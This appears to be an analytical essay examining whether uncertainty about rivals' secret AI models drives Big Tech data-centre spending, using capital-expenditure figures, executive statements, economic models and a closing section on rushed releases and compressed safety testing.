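Companies that sell shares also have to tell investors about their risks. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models". Competitors could read the filing too. But a company selling shares benefits from appearing to be ahead, so it may exaggerate in such statements.

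Some people inside the companies now want to keep the strongest models internal and give customers access only through products for particular fields, such as science or business. Competitors could then no longer buy access to a rival's latest general model and test it. They would have to rely more on leaks, on published results such as proofs, and on evaluators whose evidence the company can remove.

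## Whether uncertainty about rivals explains AI spending

AI companies keep their best models secret, but Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded, so every three months they report what they have spent on data centres and equipment and roughly what they plan to spend next. Outsiders can therefore check whether those plans changed when a rival's secret came out.

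### Five times as much as in 2023

Between July and September 2026 the four companies spent just over $210 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lasting equipment, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), who adds up the companies' reported spending each quarter in *Follow the CAPEX*, thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Growth on the year before |
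|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $150 billion | – |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | about 65% |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | about 65% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $720–740 billion | 75–80% |

Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about two thirds of the company's spending last quarter, and much of the rest goes to things like warehouses.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers, so their planned spending appears partly in the cloud companies' budgets and partly in long contracts. In November 2025 OpenAI expected to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its sales were running at about $20 billion a year, according to SpaceDaily. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments run from $567 billion, in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, to about $800 billion, in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.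 The two probably count different agreements. Even the lower figure exceeds eight years of sales at Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026.

### What executives say they fear

Executives usually defend these sums by arguing that spending too little is more dangerous than spending too much.

| Date | Executive | Which mistake worried them more | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | Spending too little | Google could use the extra equipment for years anyway |
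| September 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Spending too little | Superintelligence might arrive before Meta was ready |
| November 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Spending too little | Data centres take years to build, and demand already exceeded supply |
| December 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Either | Nobody knows when the profits will come |
| October 2026 | Ruth Porat, Alphabet | Spending too little | A company that waits until it needs the capacity is too late |

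Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* collects many such remarks. PC Gamer and CIOL both quote Altman's remark that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much. Porat's comes from an interview in Lake (2026), *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*. Zuckerberg also acknowledged the risk, pointing out that in earlier building booms, such as railways, companies took on too much debt and many went out of business.

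None of the five blamed a rival's hidden progress. Amodei came closest when he said that competition between companies, and with authoritarian countries, created "a lot of pressure to push things". But a company can feel that pressure even if it knows exactly how advanced its rivals are.

When executives do talk about falling behind, they usually mean behind something publicly visible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* that in July 2026 Pichai conceded that Google had to get better at coding but denied that it was losing the race. Customers could already compare Google's models with Anthropic's. According to The Decoder, Altman has warned that other countries are building much faster than the United States, citing chip factories and power stations, which are also hard to hide.

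Anthropic gave investors a reason closer to fear of the unknown. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its stock-market filing, the company expects to lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A rival could do this for months before outsiders noticed.

Executives have reasons not to admit such fears when they ask shareholders for $200 billion. A memo that OpenAI sent to its own investors is more revealing. According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and described its lead as "widening". These are narrow ranges for a competitor's plans two years ahead. OpenAI wanted to impress its investors, so it may have sounded surer than it was, and gigawatts don't show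 how good Anthropic's unreleased models are. Still, OpenAI was trying to build faster even though it thought it was ahead and thought it knew by how much.

The uncertainty that executives mention most often is about customers. A small calculation shows how far that alone can raise spending. Suppose that each unit of capacity that stands idle costs a company $1 million, and each unit it lacks when customers want one costs it $3 million in lost profit. The company does best to build until the chance of having enough is

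3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%.

Suppose a company loses three times as much money on each unit it is short as on each unit it leaves unused. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200 units, the company should build 175, even though it expects to need 150. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The calculation doesn't include rivals, so a rival's secret would change the answer only by changing the demand forecast.

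### Explanations that don't need secrets

Uncertainty about rivals has at least six competitors as an explanation for the spending. Each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | What would tell it apart from uncertainty about rivals |
|---|---|
| Customers want more than the companies can supply | New data centres fill at once, and plans shrink when orders do |
| More compute reliably gives better models | Plans follow a company's own training results |
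| Investors reward big plans | Share prices rise when companies raise their budgets |
| Capital is cheap | Plans shrink when cash runs short or loans get dearer |
| Governments encourage the spending | Plans change with laws, subsidies and permits |
| The prize is worth fighting for, even with full knowledge | Plans stay much the same when a rival's secret comes out |

Customer demand is the best-supported explanation for the spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Google's cloud sales had more than doubled in a year. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late delivering capacity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the shortage to last. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman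 On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports that he told a summit that only 10 or 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT.

But some of this demand comes from the race itself. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and both developers spend much of that money renting their investors' computers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes this as a loop in which the cloud companies earn twice, from their shares and from the rent. If OpenAI rents more chips because it is afraid of Anthropic, the companies that own the chips see only strong demand. The cloud companies could settle how much this matters by publishing what share of their AI sales comes from a few model developers.

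Full data centres can also lose money. Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies predicted in October that the boom would end in "massive capital destruction" because cheap Chinese models would push prices down. Porat called it illogical to think that a company with more customers than it could serve would fail to earn a return (Shontell 2026, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*). But a company may have more customers than it can serve because its prices are too low, so her reply doesn't fully answer his argument.

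The belief that more compute gives better models is harder to separate from fear of rivals, because both lead a company to buy chips. Altman calls compute the "literal key" to OpenAI's growth. One test is whether a company keeps spending when its own results disappoint. Meta's engineers were struggling with Llama 4 Behemoth in the spring of 2025, yet Meta spent $72 billion that year, the top of the range it had announced before the trouble became public. Either Meta still believed in compute after one bad model, or it was spending to catch up with competitors whose better models were already on sale, and neither reason depends on rivals keeping secrets.

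Investors have lately been pushing against higher spending. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 6 per cent the day after it raised its spending forecast in July 2026. In October they fell almost 13 per cent on the worst day in the company's history, partly because of disappointing sales growth in its search business. Microsoft's shares rose about 4 per cent after it reported strong cloud growth and spent less than analysts had predicted. Alphabet nevertheless told investors to expect significantly higher spending in 2027. Meta's profit margin fell from 40 to 20 per cent in a year (Meta, 2026). *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* attributes the fall to legal settlements as well as AI spending (Gerut, 2026). Zuckerberg told shareholders that the investments were paying off. Start-ups are in a different position, since OpenAI evidently thought that a lead in compute would attract money.

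Cheap capital probably helped the companies start spending but doesn't explain why they continue. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for new equipment, fell by 70 per cent in a year, to $62 billion. In the latest quarter, three of them had negative free cash flow. Alphabet's long-term debt more than quadrupled in the year to June. None of the four cut its plans in response. But they can still borrow easily, so this doesn't show whether they would keep spending if they couldn't.

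A rough calculation suggests that interest rates matter less than how long the equipment lasts. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) sets out what AI equipment has to earn each year: its cost spread over its useful life, its running costs, and a return on the money tied up in it. Suppose that all $730 billion of this year's spending lasts six years and the money costs 5 per cent a year. The equipment then has to earn

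730/6 + 0.05 × 730 ≈ $158 billion a year,

before electricity and staff. If the money cost 10 per cent instead, the figure would be about $195 billion. If the money still cost 5 per cent but the equipment lasted only three years, the figure would be $280 billion. A company that expects its chips to stay useful for six years can put up with much dearer loans.

Government policy has encouraged the boom. OpenAI announced a $500 billion data centre project with Oracle and SoftBank at the White House in January 2025, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But spending grew by about 65 per cent in 2024, under President Biden, and by about the same in 2025, under Trump, though the two presidents took very different approaches to AI. Policy probably affects where companies build, and how quickly they get permits and power, more than whether they build.

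### A contest with open books

The last explanation in the table is a contest in which everyone would spend heavily even with full knowledge of their rivals. The four big companies already know one another's budgets, as the two firms did in the $100 billion example, and they still spend heavily.

According to *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026), if a slightly better model earns far more than the next best, each company has an incentive to invest as much as it can raise. Most will lose money, and they may all know this beforehand. Companies that spend until their spare cash runs out are behaving as the paper predicts.

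Evidence on how quickly models lose their value comes from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They followed models sold between February 2024 and October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch from one company's model to another's very easily. Twelve weeks after its launch period, a typical frontier model had lost half its share of the market's revenue, and after a year it had lost 96 per cent. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share, while price competition accounted for almost none. (Because the whole market grew about twelvefold in a year, such a model's revenue in dollars hardly fell.)

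Losses this fast would frighten any developer, but they are also predictable. Zhang and colleagues could forecast them fairly well by multiplying how much buyers cared about capability by how fast rivals' models were improving. A developer that knows only the public trend can work out roughly what will happen if it stops improving its models, but not when a particular rival will make its next jump. Large businesses switch suppliers less readily than OpenRouter's customers, so losses elsewhere may well be slower, but developers have the same reason to keep improving their models.

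Economists disagree about whether this contest wastes money. *The AI investment race* estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. Zhang and colleagues find that developers invest too little in their models. By their estimate, for every $100 of benefit that a new model gives buyers beyond what they pay, it takes about $75 of business from competitors. Buyers gain more than competitors lose, so society would be better off with more new models. The calculation assumes that rivals don't change their plans in response, and it covers models but not data centres, so both studies could be right about what they measure. Neither study measured how much of the spending would disappear if companies could see one another's unreleased models.

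### What happened when secrets came out

DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest surprise so far, and none of the four companies cut its budget afterward. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in 2025, more than it had planned. Fear of China could still be a motive, since R1 would have confirmed that fear.

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, and Chow reported that it surprised many people in Washington. Six days later, Alphabet raised its spending forecast for the year to $195–205 billion. The release is unlikely to have caused the increase, because a company can hardly rethink a $200 billion budget in six days, and the four companies had already been raising their forecasts. Their combined forecast rose from a little over $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July.

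Over the next three months OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model that nobody outside the company had known about, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These events would have given a company reason to change its budget if it set that budget by guessing at rivals' hidden models. But in October the four companies' combined forecast for the year was $720–740 billion, almost the same as in July. Microsoft changed its forecast because of late deliveries, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and the other two left theirs unchanged.

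This test is weaker than it looks because companies order chips and buildings long in advance. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times what it will spend this year. Plans for 2027 and 2028 would provide a more sensitive test, but so far the companies have described them only in phrases such as "meaningfully more".

Anthropic has even less room to react. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has to pay for the computing capacity it has reserved, while its customers can leave whenever they like. Even if Anthropic learned that OpenAI was far behind, it would still owe that money.

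### Whether better-informed companies spend less

If ignorance about rivals raised spending, companies that knew more about their rivals should spend less. Amazon and Google know more than most about Anthropic because they own part of it and rent it computers. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. Meta develops its own models and has no comparable stake in Anthropic or OpenAI.

The better-informed companies spend more in dollars. Amazon forecasts spending of $220 billion in 2026, Google's parent Alphabet $195–205 billion and Microsoft $170 billion, compared with $135–145 billion for Meta. But Meta spends more relative to its revenue than Alphabet does, with third-quarter capital spending at about 54 per cent of revenue compared with about 41 per cent. Meta's spending is also harder to attribute to customer demand, because it has no cloud business as large as the other three companies'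 and needs most of its computers for its own products.

That slightly supports the idea that companies spend more when they know less about their rivals. But four companies are too few to show it, and they differ in many other ways. Amazon, for example, spends heavily partly because Anthropic is its customer, so the relationship that gives it information also gives it a reason to build.

Google offers a slightly better comparison, since it competes with Anthropic but, as a partner in Project Glasswing, could probably try Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By July, Google's spending forecast for the year had risen by $20 billion. Amazon's had risen by the same amount and Microsoft's probably by more. Meta, which Anthropic did not list as a partner, had also raised its forecast. Access to a rival's secret model does not seem to have made Google behave differently from the others.

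### Release dates and safety tests

A company needs years to change its building plans but can bring a release forward in a day, so fear of rivals should affect release dates first. OpenAI has hurried at least three times because of a competitor. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week, and The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The conference date was public, but OpenAI could only guess what Google would announce, so this is one of the better examples of a company racing a rival whose plans it didn't know.

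Altman also promised to bring releases forward after R1. In December 2025 he declared a "code red" because Google's Gemini 3 was doing so well, and The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved up the launch of GPT-5.2. Both times OpenAI was reacting to a model that anyone could use.

Testing has also become quicker. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. By April 2025 some testers had only days to examine new models, according to the Financial Times, whose sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. Both explanations are probably true. In July 2026 Google's managers told analysts to expect larger Gemini models and "faster release cycles" (S&P Global, 2026), but AI that helps with research would speed up releases even at a company with no competitors. To tell haste from efficiency, outsiders would need to know how long each model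 spent in testing, which tests the developer skipped and whether users later found dangers that the tests had missed, but developers do not publish this information consistently.

Under the safety policy it adopted in April 2025, OpenAI may loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly, so a rumour about a rival would not be enough if OpenAI keeps its promise.

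In other cases, companies delayed or withheld releases to their own disadvantage. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open model for more safety tests at almost the same time that Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open competitor. In 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, and OpenAI paused some of its training and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Each time, the company had found or suspected a danger in its own model and gave that more weight than whatever it imagined its rivals were doing.

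Most delays that outsiders hear about are product delays, and a company that delays a product can keep using the model internally. Anthropic told investors it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow frontier model development unless the rest of the industry did too. It can therefore release its models cautiously and still build the next ones as fast as it can.
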